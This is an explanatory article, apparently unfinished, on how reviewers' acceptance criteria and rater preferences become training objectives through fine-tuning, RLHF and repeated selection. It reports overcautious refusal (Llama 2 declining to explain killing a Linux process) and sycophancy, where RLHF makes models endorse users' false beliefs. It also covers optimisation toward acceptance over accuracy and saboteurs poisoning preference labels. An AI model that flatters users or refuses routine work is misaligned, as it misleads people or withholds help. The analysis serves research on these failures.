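# How data reviewers' acceptance criteria become an AI model's training objective

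## How people accept and reject training data

Companies first train AI models such as chatbots to predict text, using a vast collection of writing, and then train them further on data that people produce for the purpose. Some people write answers for the model to imitate, some label existing material, and some compare the model's outputs and pick the better one. Reviewers check much of this work and decide whether the company will use it. The model then learns from the work these reviewers accept, and their standards can differ from what the company wants.

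Suppose a user has asked a chatbot for "a handful of ideas" for a retirement party. A company pays a contributor (a person who produces training data) to write the answer the chatbot should have given. The contributor offers three ideas and works each one out in detail. The answer goes to a reviewer, who decides whether the company accepts, pays for and uses it. The reviewer has a few minutes to check the answer against a checklist, which includes "follows the user's instructions". The reviewer takes "a handful" to mean five, so the answer fails. The contributor adds two thin ideas, resubmits and passes. The next time a similar prompt comes up, the contributor writes five short ideas from the start.

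The example's details are invented, but the ambiguity is real. HumanSignal's *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide to a data-labelling program, gives "a handful of ideas" as an example of wording that reviewers will grade inconsistently until a project lead rules on it. Sending rejected work back for correction is also common. In Kognic's *Accept/ reject tasks*, the manual for another labelling program, a rejected task goes back to the original annotator with the reviewer's correction requests, and then returns to the reviewer. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, like the few minutes in the example, and unclear evaluation metrics among the working conditions of US data workers.

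The party answer is demonstration data, an example of desired behaviour that a model learns to imitate. Annotation data consists of labels that people attach to existing items ("safe" or "unsafe" on a chatbot's reply, say), or short texts that they write to fit a given label. Preference data records which of two or more model outputs a person preferred. People who score or compare outputs are called raters. A rater who picks one output rejects the others only relative to it. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer may still be wrong, since all the options may be wrong.

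### From the hiring test to the training run

Developers start rejecting people before any data exists, when they choose who will produce and judge it. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 by training GPT-3 on human feedback. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement, and looked for a score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. A test like this removes careless applicants, but it also favours people who already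 judge as the researchers do.

Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, hired 30,000 of them in 2025, according to Fortune (2026); an AI system interviews applicants, and staff review the result. TELUS Digital requires no professional experience from the raters it recruits through its *Content Reviewer* advert, but it does set an assessment.

Reviewers who pass screening receive a guideline. Lambert writes that when a developer buys preference data from a vendor, the two agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The guideline often includes a rubric, a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for scoring an output. A rater on the gig platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that raters check whether a cover letter uses the experience named in the job description, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. Guidelines can also exclude items. Ouyang and colleagues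 told their contractors to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, so the hardest requests to interpret were less likely to reach the training data.

In Label Studio, a reviewer can accept an item, fix and accept it, or reject it. On projects with a single layer of review, an accepted item goes straight into production, so HumanSignal warns that a reviewer's mistake can do more damage than an annotator's. Encord, which also makes labelling software, lets reviewers approve a task even if it still has open issues or rejected labels. On some projects, managers check the reviewers by placing anchor items, whose quality is already known, among the ordinary work.

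Rejection matters to contributors because it can affect their pay. TELUS Digital pays by completed task, at an estimated 14 dollars an hour, and says that earnings may vary with quality and productivity requirements. Contributors can also lose the job. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their tasks. The projects can include more than ten thousand people.

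The developer has the last chance to reject data. Vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches, and Lambert expects developers to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want. Outsiders can seldom examine this process. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

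*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an academic project to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, does describe its data review in detail. The researchers hired annotators through a data-annotation firm. About 200 candidates took a test marked against the researchers' answer key, and the project kept the 70 who scored at least 90 per cent. These annotators labelled each question-and-answer pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as financial crime or self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the project produced both annotation and preference data. Each finished batch went to the firm's quality-control team and then to the researchers, who sampled at least 10 per cent of it. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the sample. At least two researchers had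 to approve any rejection.

Two layers of checking still let through many labels that the researchers would dispute. In a batch of 1,000 labels, they might read 100. If they would have disputed 15 per cent of the whole batch, a random sample of that size would still pass about one time in ten, and the 900 unread labels would be accepted too. Dai and colleagues considered full agreement unrealistic and too expensive. They also worried that requiring it would add the research team's own biases to the data. This is a real concern, because an annotator who wants batches to pass does best by predicting what the researchers would answer.

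### How accepted data becomes a training objective

Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model to reproduce chosen examples. Training lowers a number called the loss. For a prompt x and an accepted answer y, the loss is

L = −log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The loss falls as accepted answers become more probable. Rejected answers do not appear in it, and neither does anyone's reason for accepting the others. Training on accepted answers alone turns out to act much like a reward for acceptance.

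Preference data needs another step. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y), so as to predict which output raters would prefer. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give A a 50 per cent chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives it about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88 per cent. The difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over all the comparisons. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would not change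 it, and a high reward does not prove that an answer is good in absolute terms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The central part of the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximised was the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that starting point, and β sets its strength. For InstructGPT they used demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts and rankings on about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs and so yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

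The contractors who produced those rankings agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If they chose independently and every pair were equally hard, a rater would go against the majority about one time in six. Most comparisons had only one rater, so there is no way to tell from the data which choices those were. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other at about the same rate. The reward models also picked up more than the quirks of individuals. When Ouyang and colleagues trained them on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6 per cent, only slightly below the 72.4 per cent for the groups used in training. The contractors evidently shared much of their standard, though this doesn't show that it was the standard OpenAI wanted.

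### Guideline, criterion and goal

The written guideline, the acceptance criterion and the intended goal are easy to confuse. The guideline is what the company tells people to do. The criterion is the standard a reviewer or rater actually uses to accept or prefer an item. The goal is what the developer wants the model to do. In the party example, the data reflected only the criterion, which was that an answer have five ideas. The guideline was to follow the user's instructions, and the goal was presumably a useful answer.

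InstructGPT probably learned to hedge because of the instructions given to its raters. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected that raters therefore tended to favour answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. Their explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

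A training guideline can also differ from the intended goal. While collecting training data, the same researchers told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the priority, "since this is what we really care about". Even raters who followed the training guideline perfectly would have missed that goal. This mismatch was a design choice, so it isn't reviewer-induced drift, which is movement of the data or the model away from the intended goal because of the criteria reviewers apply, or because those criteria change. Some of the criteria reviewers apply are never written down. Lambert observes that developers often don't think to mention the taste for flattery and agreement in the labelling instructions.

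The loss is also distinct from the behaviour that a model learns. During supervised fine-tuning of InstructGPT, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes, because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) point out that RLHF developers train the reward model, train the language model and evaluate the result separately, and that nothing guarantees that success in one step carries over to the next. Their example is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Raters are unlikely to have wanted that refusal. A skewed criterion in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that the model's behaviour is skewed, and a model can behave oddly even if nobody held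 a criterion that favoured the behaviour.

### What raters are for

We can tell whether data has drifted only if we know whose judgement it should have matched. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of what annotators contribute. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, roughly as a legislature's does. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has this authority, which would require a random or representative group and designers who consent to be bound by its decisions.

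Each account calls for a different way of choosing and checking raters, and each implies a different view of drift.

| Account | Whom to choose | How to check them | What counts as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | Labels depart from what the designers would have chosen |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement among raters | Labels become less accurate, even if the designers like them |
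| Evidence about a community's views | People who represent the community or know it well | Avoid both tests, since disagreement may be real | Labels stop matching the community's range of views |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Avoid both tests, since the group sets the standard | The group stops being representative, or the designers override it |

Suppose raters grow more tolerant of swearing over a year, but the designers do not. If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment, the data has drifted, and the remedy is to retrain or replace the tolerant raters. If the raters serve as evidence of public taste, it matters whether the public has changed too. If the raters have the authority to set the rule, they have changed it, and replacing them would distort the data.

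Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. That fits the hiring test, though the same passage also lists the contractors and OpenAI's customers as sources of the model's preferences. A 2022 Anthropic project falls under evidence in Coyne's scheme because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Many teams mix the accounts without noticing. An instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whether a rater should apply company policy, public opinion or personal judgement, and Coyne suspects that this partly explains low agreement between raters.

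Coyne would choose according to the question, using evidence for the correct dose of a medicine, authority for whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, and extension for the chatbot's tone of voice. The intended goal can include all three, since a developer may want the model to match the developer's own taste, the facts, or the verdict of a fairly chosen panel.

### Selection and adaptation

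Whichever account applies, reviewers' criteria affect the model in two ways. The first is data selection, which changes the mix of items even if contributors don't change how they work. The second is contributor adaptation, in which contributors change how they work to get their items accepted.

Suppose that half of all answers to prompts asking for a "handful" of ideas contain five ideas and half contain three, and that reviewers accept 80 per cent of the five-idea answers and 40 per cent of the three-idea answers. Selection alone makes five-idea answers two thirds of the accepted data. If contributors notice the preference and start giving five ideas in three quarters of their answers, that share rises to 86 per cent. The overall acceptance rate also rises, from 60 to 70 per cent, so a manager who watches only that rate will conclude that the work is getting better.

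Some projects keep their criteria secret so that contributors can't adapt to them. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers on OpenAI work not to reveal why they suspect a contributor of using AI: "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." The signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but an honest contributor who writes quickly and uses dashes often can't find out why reviewers suspected them.

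## Why selecting and ranking data trains a model toward acceptance

A model that learns to imitate accepted answers also learns to get its own answers accepted. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to do mathematics, lists the reward behind each of several training methods. Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward, but the paper says its reward "can be regarded as human selection". A few lines of algebra show how far this comparison holds.

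### Imitation raises a floor under the acceptance rate

Take a single prompt and call an answer to it y. Before review, answers follow a distribution p, so p(y) is the probability that a contributor, or an earlier version of the model, writes y. Let a(y) be the chance that a reviewer accepts y, and let A be the average acceptance rate over all the answers. The accepted data then follow the distribution

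q(y) = p(y) a(y) / A.

If reviewers accept an answer at twice the average rate, it is twice as common in the accepted data as it was before review.

Now train a model, p_θ, on the accepted data, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the same reviewers judged its answers, they would accept a share E_θ[a], the average of a(y) over the answers the model writes. The definition of q implies that a(y) = A q(y) / p(y), so

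E_θ[a] = A · E_q[p_θ(y) / p(y)],

where E_q is an average over the accepted data. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

log E_θ[a] ≥ log A + E_q[log p_θ(y) − log p(y)].

Training changes only one term on the right, E_q[log p_θ(y)], which is the supervised fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the model's acceptance rate. The bound still holds if the model writes acceptable answers that never occurred under p, because those answers can only add to the acceptance rate.

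Qin and Springenberg (2025) made this argument for language models in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, using a sparse reward. They showed that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises directly. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) had already derived the logarithmic form for reinforcement learning in general in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, and credited a line of work going back to 1997.

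*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the bound without its constants, the terms that don't depend on the model. Those constants matter because without them the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive. An acceptance rate is never negative, so the inequality holds for any model, trained or not. The logarithmic form is more informative because its lower bound is exactly A when p_θ equals p and rises above A with any better fit to the accepted data.

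This guarantee is most useful when the model wrote the drafts itself. If people wrote them, p describes those people, and the floor exceeds A only if the model predicts the accepted drafts better than p does. Human prose is hard to predict, so a newly fine-tuned model may well fall short. The floor can also be far below the true rate, and Zhu and colleagues note that the gap widens as the model moves away from the distribution that supplied its data. Qin and Springenberg narrow it by weighting the accepted examples unequally, which makes fine-tuning behave more like reinforcement learning, and so more like directly optimizing for acceptance.

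### Polished drafts

Suppose half the drafts are polished and half are plain. Reviewers accept 90 per cent of the polished drafts and 30 per cent of the plain ones, regardless of accuracy. Suppose also that polished drafts are correct 50 per cent of the time and plain ones 70 per cent, perhaps because writers who spend their time on style check fewer facts. A model learns to reproduce the accepted drafts exactly. It then writes the next round of drafts, which the same reviewers filter.

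| Rounds of selection | Polished drafts | Acceptance rate | Correct drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% | 51% |

Each round triples the odds that a draft is polished, because reviewers accept polished drafts three times as often. The acceptance rate rises by 28 points, while accuracy falls by nine. Accuracy falls because reviewers ignore it and reward polish, and polished drafts happen to contain mistakes more often.

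After the first round, the bound guarantees an acceptance rate of only 68 per cent, while the true rate is 75 per cent. A model that copies the accepted data perfectly has an acceptance rate of A + Var(a)/A, where A and Var(a) are the mean and variance of the acceptance probability across drafts before selection. Here that is 0.6 + 0.09/0.6 = 0.75. The gain comes entirely from the variance, so if reviewers accepted every draft with the same probability, training on the accepted drafts would not raise the acceptance rate.

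A similar formula covers any other trait. If g(y) measures the trait (1 for a correct draft and 0 for a wrong one, say), selection changes its average by

E_q[g] − E_p[g] = Cov_p(g, a) / A.

The covariance is positive if drafts with more of the trait tend to be accepted more often, and negative if they tend to be accepted less often. In the example, the covariance between correctness and acceptance is −0.03. Dividing by 0.6 gives the five-point fall in the first round.

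### Repeated selection

One round of filtering can't make a perfect imitator better than the data it imitates, so the model in the example can't get past 75 per cent polished drafts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) attributes this limit to discarding the rejected answers. A developer could instead train the model to make those answers less likely, but the simplest way of doing so is unstable, because the training objective grows without limit as the probability of any one rejected answer approaches zero. Discarding the rejected answers avoids this problem but keeps the model close to the source of its data until the developer samples new answers. Methods such as STaR and ReST therefore have a language model write answers, filter them and train on those that remain, and developers can repeat the cycle.

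Image platforms run a similar cycle with their users as the reviewers. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains the enlarged pictures, which other developers can use for training. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this process. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x_k with probability

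e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))),

where r is a reward that stands for the user's taste. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The developer trains the next model on the chosen outputs alone. As K grows, the new distribution approaches

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) e^(r(x)) / E[e^r],

where t counts the rounds and the average is over p_t. This is the formula for accepted data with e^r in place of the acceptance probability. For a finite K the effect is weaker, since no output can become more than K times as common in one round.

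After t rounds, the weights multiply to e^(t·r(x)). An RLHF run that reaches its optimum multiplies the starting distribution by e^(r(x)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. So t rounds of choosing and retraining give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t, without fitting a reward model or running a reinforcement learning algorithm. The same is true of the polished drafts if the reward is log a(y), so three rounds of accepting and rejecting are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/3.

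Repeated selection reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The process therefore settles only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward, the highest that the original model could reach. They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was an image classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

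In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picked. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven because the classifier had higher confidence in some classes than others. Human reviewers could plausibly have the same effect. If they pass the answers they can check with confidence, topics that are hard to check will become rarer, even if no reviewer dislikes those topics.

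All this assumes that every chooser has the same taste. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction of the choosers work against the users. They had in mind a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform, but the algebra doesn't depend on motive, so a hurried reviewer with a mistaken criterion has the same effect as a saboteur who applies it on purpose. The result again depends on a covariance. The model still moves toward what users like if the saboteurs' reward is positively correlated with the users' reward, but this is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

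In the CIFAR-10 experiments, simulated users ranked the image classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. The attackers reversed 20 per cent of the preference labels. When an algorithm picked the labels whose reversal would do the most damage, the model came to generate mainly the classes that users liked least, including horses and ships. When the attackers picked labels at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of airplanes and cars, though the results varied considerably between runs. A project manager who knows only that a fifth of the labels are wrong therefore knows little about what the model will generate. The effect of ordinary reviewers' mistakes probably falls between these two cases, because nobody selects the mistakes to do harm, but reviewers who share a checklist and a deadline will tend to make the same ones.

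### When preferences follow the model

The tastes of people who choose among a model's outputs may also change as they see more of them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe users' taste as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an output. After each round of retraining, these numbers move slightly toward the average features of the model's new output. For example, a reviewer who reads hundreds of five-item lists may come to see five items as normal.

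If the developer trains only on chosen outputs, this system can settle into many different states. In each one, the model produces a single kind of output and users' taste matches it. Any output with a large enough head start can take over, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in". Satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem, because by then users would like what they were getting.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, simulated users began with a preference for airplanes, and the share of airplanes in the model's output rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. These results are weak evidence for the effect of drifting taste, because the initial preference was strong and a fixed taste produces the same collapse. Varying how quickly tastes adapted mainly changed how fast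 preferences drifted, and the lock-in remained.

Developers can counter the collapse by adding reference data, a fixed set of examples that doesn't pass through the loop. Wei and colleagues proved that with enough reference data, the system has one resting point and reaches it from any start. If users choose with a sharpness of 1 (the number that multiplies the reward in the choice formula), the proof holds only if chosen outputs make up less than 0.3 per cent of the training data. At the sharpness of 5 used in the experiments, that limit is practically zero. Yet the class proportions stayed nearly equal when chosen outputs made up 10 per cent of the data, so the condition is probably far stricter than it needs to be.

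Ferbach and colleagues have a less demanding result for fixed tastes. It limits how far the model can move from the reference data if chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training mix, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. For users who choose among four pictures, that means less than a quarter. The average reward still rises above its starting level, so the reference data slows the model's shift toward outputs that users approve of but doesn't stop it.

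Mixing reference data into training moves the model toward that data, which may not match the intended goal. When Wei and Zhang mixed real photographs into the sabotaged training data, the output moved back toward the class proportions of the photographs, but not toward the users' preferences. If the same reviewers accepted the old human demonstrations that a developer uses as reference data, those demonstrations contain the same skew, so the developer should check who accepted them.

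### Ranking and the covariance theorem

When raters rank outputs, their criterion reaches the language model through a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes an unwanted behavior more common. They mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Sycophancy often increases after RLHF, and OpenAI attributed one such increase, in a GPT-4o update, partly to short-term user feedback.

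Their β is the inverse of the penalty strength used so far. A larger β now means a weaker penalty and more pressure to score highly. With a reward r(y) for each answer to a given prompt, RLHF that reaches its optimum turns the base model's distribution into

π(y) = π_base(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) under the base model and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any trait g, the change in its average is then

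E_π[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

This formula is the same as the one for the polished drafts, except for the weight. RLHF makes the model endorse a false belief more often exactly when the average weight e^(βr) is higher for the base model's endorsements than for its corrections.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30 per cent of the base model's answers endorse it. The reward model gives every endorsement a reward of 1 and every correction 0.5. At β = 2, the endorsements have a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and the corrections a weight of e ≈ 2.72. The new share of endorsements is

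0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72) ≈ 0.54.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward lead of 0.5 means raters pick the endorsement in about 62 per cent of comparisons. That fairly mild preference is enough to make a minority habit the majority one. At β = 4, the habit's share would be about 76 per cent.

Under weak optimisation, a habit becomes more common if its mean reward is higher than that of the alternative. If the habit's base rate is s, its share changes by roughly β × s(1 − s) × the gap between the means. In the example, the change is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, which would take the share from 30 to 51 per cent, close to the exact answer.

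Under strong optimisation, a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every endorsement earns 1, while 95 per cent of corrections earn 0 and the other 5 per cent are so good that they earn 5. Endorsements have the higher mean, 1 against 0.25. Their share rises from 30 to 31 per cent at β = 0.5 but drops to 12 per cent at β = 1, because the excellent corrections now dominate. A developer who checks only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, could predict the wrong direction. A few endorsements with exceptional rewards can have the opposite effect.

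Shapira and colleagues proved a matching result for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the developer returns the one with the highest reward. Here the weight is U(y)^(N−1), where U(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. The proof assumes that no two answers tie for the top score. The four procedures differ only in the weight they put on each output:

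| Procedure | Weight on output y |
|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting single items | a(y) |
| Choosing one output from a very large set | e^(r(y)) |
| RLHF at its optimum | e^(βr(y)) |
| Best-of-N sampling | U(y)^(N−1) |

In every row, the change in a trait is its covariance with the weight, divided by the average weight. Unlike RLHF, best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. If every endorsement outscores every correction and the developer samples four answers, best-of-N returns an endorsement unless all four are corrections. All four are corrections 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of the time, so 76 per cent of the returned answers endorse the false belief. This figure would be the same if endorsements scored 0.01 higher than corrections instead of 0.5 higher.

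### From raters' choices to rewards

In RLHF, the reward gap that optimisation can amplify comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log-odds that a rater prefers the endorsement in each pair, then average them across all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the comparisons are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap. Its sign then determines whether light optimisation makes endorsement more or less common.

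Raters can prefer endorsements to corrections in most comparisons even when the mean reward favours corrections. Suppose 80 per cent of endorsements are tactful and beat corrections in 70 per cent of comparisons, while the other 20 per cent are fawning and win only 1 per cent. Endorsements then win about 56 per cent of their comparisons with corrections. But the fawning ones lose so heavily that the average log-odds of an endorsement winning are −0.24, so the mean reward favours corrections.

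Real raters don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues construct an artificial set of inconsistent preferences for which the average log-odds are positive but the reward gap is negative. Positive average log-odds still imply a positive gap if the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose all true and predicted choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average. Average log-odds above about 0.22 (equivalent to winning 56 per cent of equally matched comparisons) then guarantee a positive gap.

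Raters may prefer an answer that endorses something false because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since that person is more likely to share the misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but a developer could do so cheaply by giving the same pairs of answers to independent raters.

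The reward model may also simplify the raters' criterion. To explain why RLHF works well with limited data, Swamy et al. (2026) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a relatively simple reward model can learn the task from preference data. In their account, reinforcement learning then returns only language models that are optimal for that reward model. But if the reward model has learned "agrees with the user" as one of its simple patterns, reinforcement learning concentrates on models that exploit that pattern.

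### Do reward models score agreement higher?

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The mean reward was higher for agreement than for correction on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

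These reward models gave correction a higher mean reward than agreement on most prompts, but not on a large minority, which a single overall average could have hidden. To test whether the gap in mean reward predicts behaviour, the researchers split the prompts by which response had the higher mean reward and applied best-of-N sampling with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and fell on the others. A version of that language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

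The sampling test supports the predicted direction well, though the same reward models both picked the answers and measured the gap. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain. Instructions to support the user may also produce warmer or more confident prose, and the test did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may reflect style. A few prompts, such as one asking the model's favourite colour, contain no false belief to correct. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

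As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing endorsement is

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) of endorsements and corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the example, λ = ½ log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns the share of endorsements to 30 per cent. Among all the models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, the result is the one closest to ordinary RLHF, so it gives up as little as possible of whatever else the raters taught.

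The proposal is theoretical, although the paper cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N sampling. The penalty needs a detector that can recognise agreement even when a model only hints at it, and optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right. The penalty restores the base model's behaviour, so if the base model endorses false beliefs 30 per cent of the time, the trained model will too.

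### When the argument fails

Selection is harmless, and often useful, if acceptance tracks the goal. Suppose the reviewers of the polished drafts ignored style and accepted 90 per cent of correct drafts and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 60 to 82 per cent after one round and to 98 per cent after three. In mathematics, a developer can come close to this by checking final answers automatically. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of fine-tuning that does so, with a correctness rule as the implicit reward. Such a check can still accept a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

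Suppose acceptance partly tracks correctness. Reviewers still accept polished drafts three times as often as plain ones, but among equally polished drafts they accept correct ones 10 per cent more often than wrong ones. Accuracy falls to about 57 per cent over the first two rounds, because reviewers favour polish more strongly than correctness. It then recovers and passes its original level in the fifth round, because drafts that are both polished and correct are accepted most often. Whether slightly attentive reviewers make the model less accurate can therefore depend on how many rounds the developer runs.

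The argument also depends on the base model's outputs varying. If the model never endorses a false belief, reweighting its answers can't make it start. If it does so 1 per cent of the time, the reward gap in the earlier example raises the share to only 2.7 per cent at β = 2. But strong optimisation can make even rare answers common. At β = 10, the share rises from 1 per cent to 60 per cent.

The exact formulas assume unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum for each prompt separately. In practice, developers have finite datasets and often stop training early, and a model may carry a habit from one prompt to another or fail to learn it at all. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations could change the predicted effect. The covariance is therefore better evidence of which direction training pushes a model than of how far the model will move.

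The selection formulas also take the first drafts as given, but contributor adaptation changes p before a reviewer has rejected anything.

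## How contributors adapt to reviewers: surveys, interviews and reporting

Contributors soon find out whether their work has passed, but companies often don't tell them what it is for. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Katya, a former content marketer who wrote prompts, ideal answers and checklists for the data company Mercor. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and never explained the project's purpose. Many contributors would like to know. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 2023) surveyed people who do small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Asked what would help with confusing questions, 69.1 per cent of respondents chose the purpose of the question, more than any other option.

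Without that information, a contributor mainly has acceptance to go by, and pay and future work depend on it.

### Where the effort goes

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (the company) pays an agent (the contributor) for work that the principal can only partly observe. Suppose a contributor has an hour to write an answer. A reviewer can easily check some features, such as length, format and tone, but will struggle with others, such as whether an obscure fact is right. If the contributor spends v minutes on the visible features and h minutes on the hidden ones, let the answer's value to the developer be

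√v + √h,

so that each extra minute on either kind adds less than the one before. The reviewer's score, which decides acceptance, is

√v + k√h,

where k measures how well the reviewer notices hidden quality, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

The score is highest when one more minute would add the same amount on either side, which happens when h/v = k². If k is 1, the contributor spends half an hour on each. If k is 0.5, the contributor spends 12 minutes on the hidden features, and if k is 0.2, just over two. With k at 0.5, moving from an even split to the highest-scoring one raises the score and lowers the answer's value, each by about 5 per cent.

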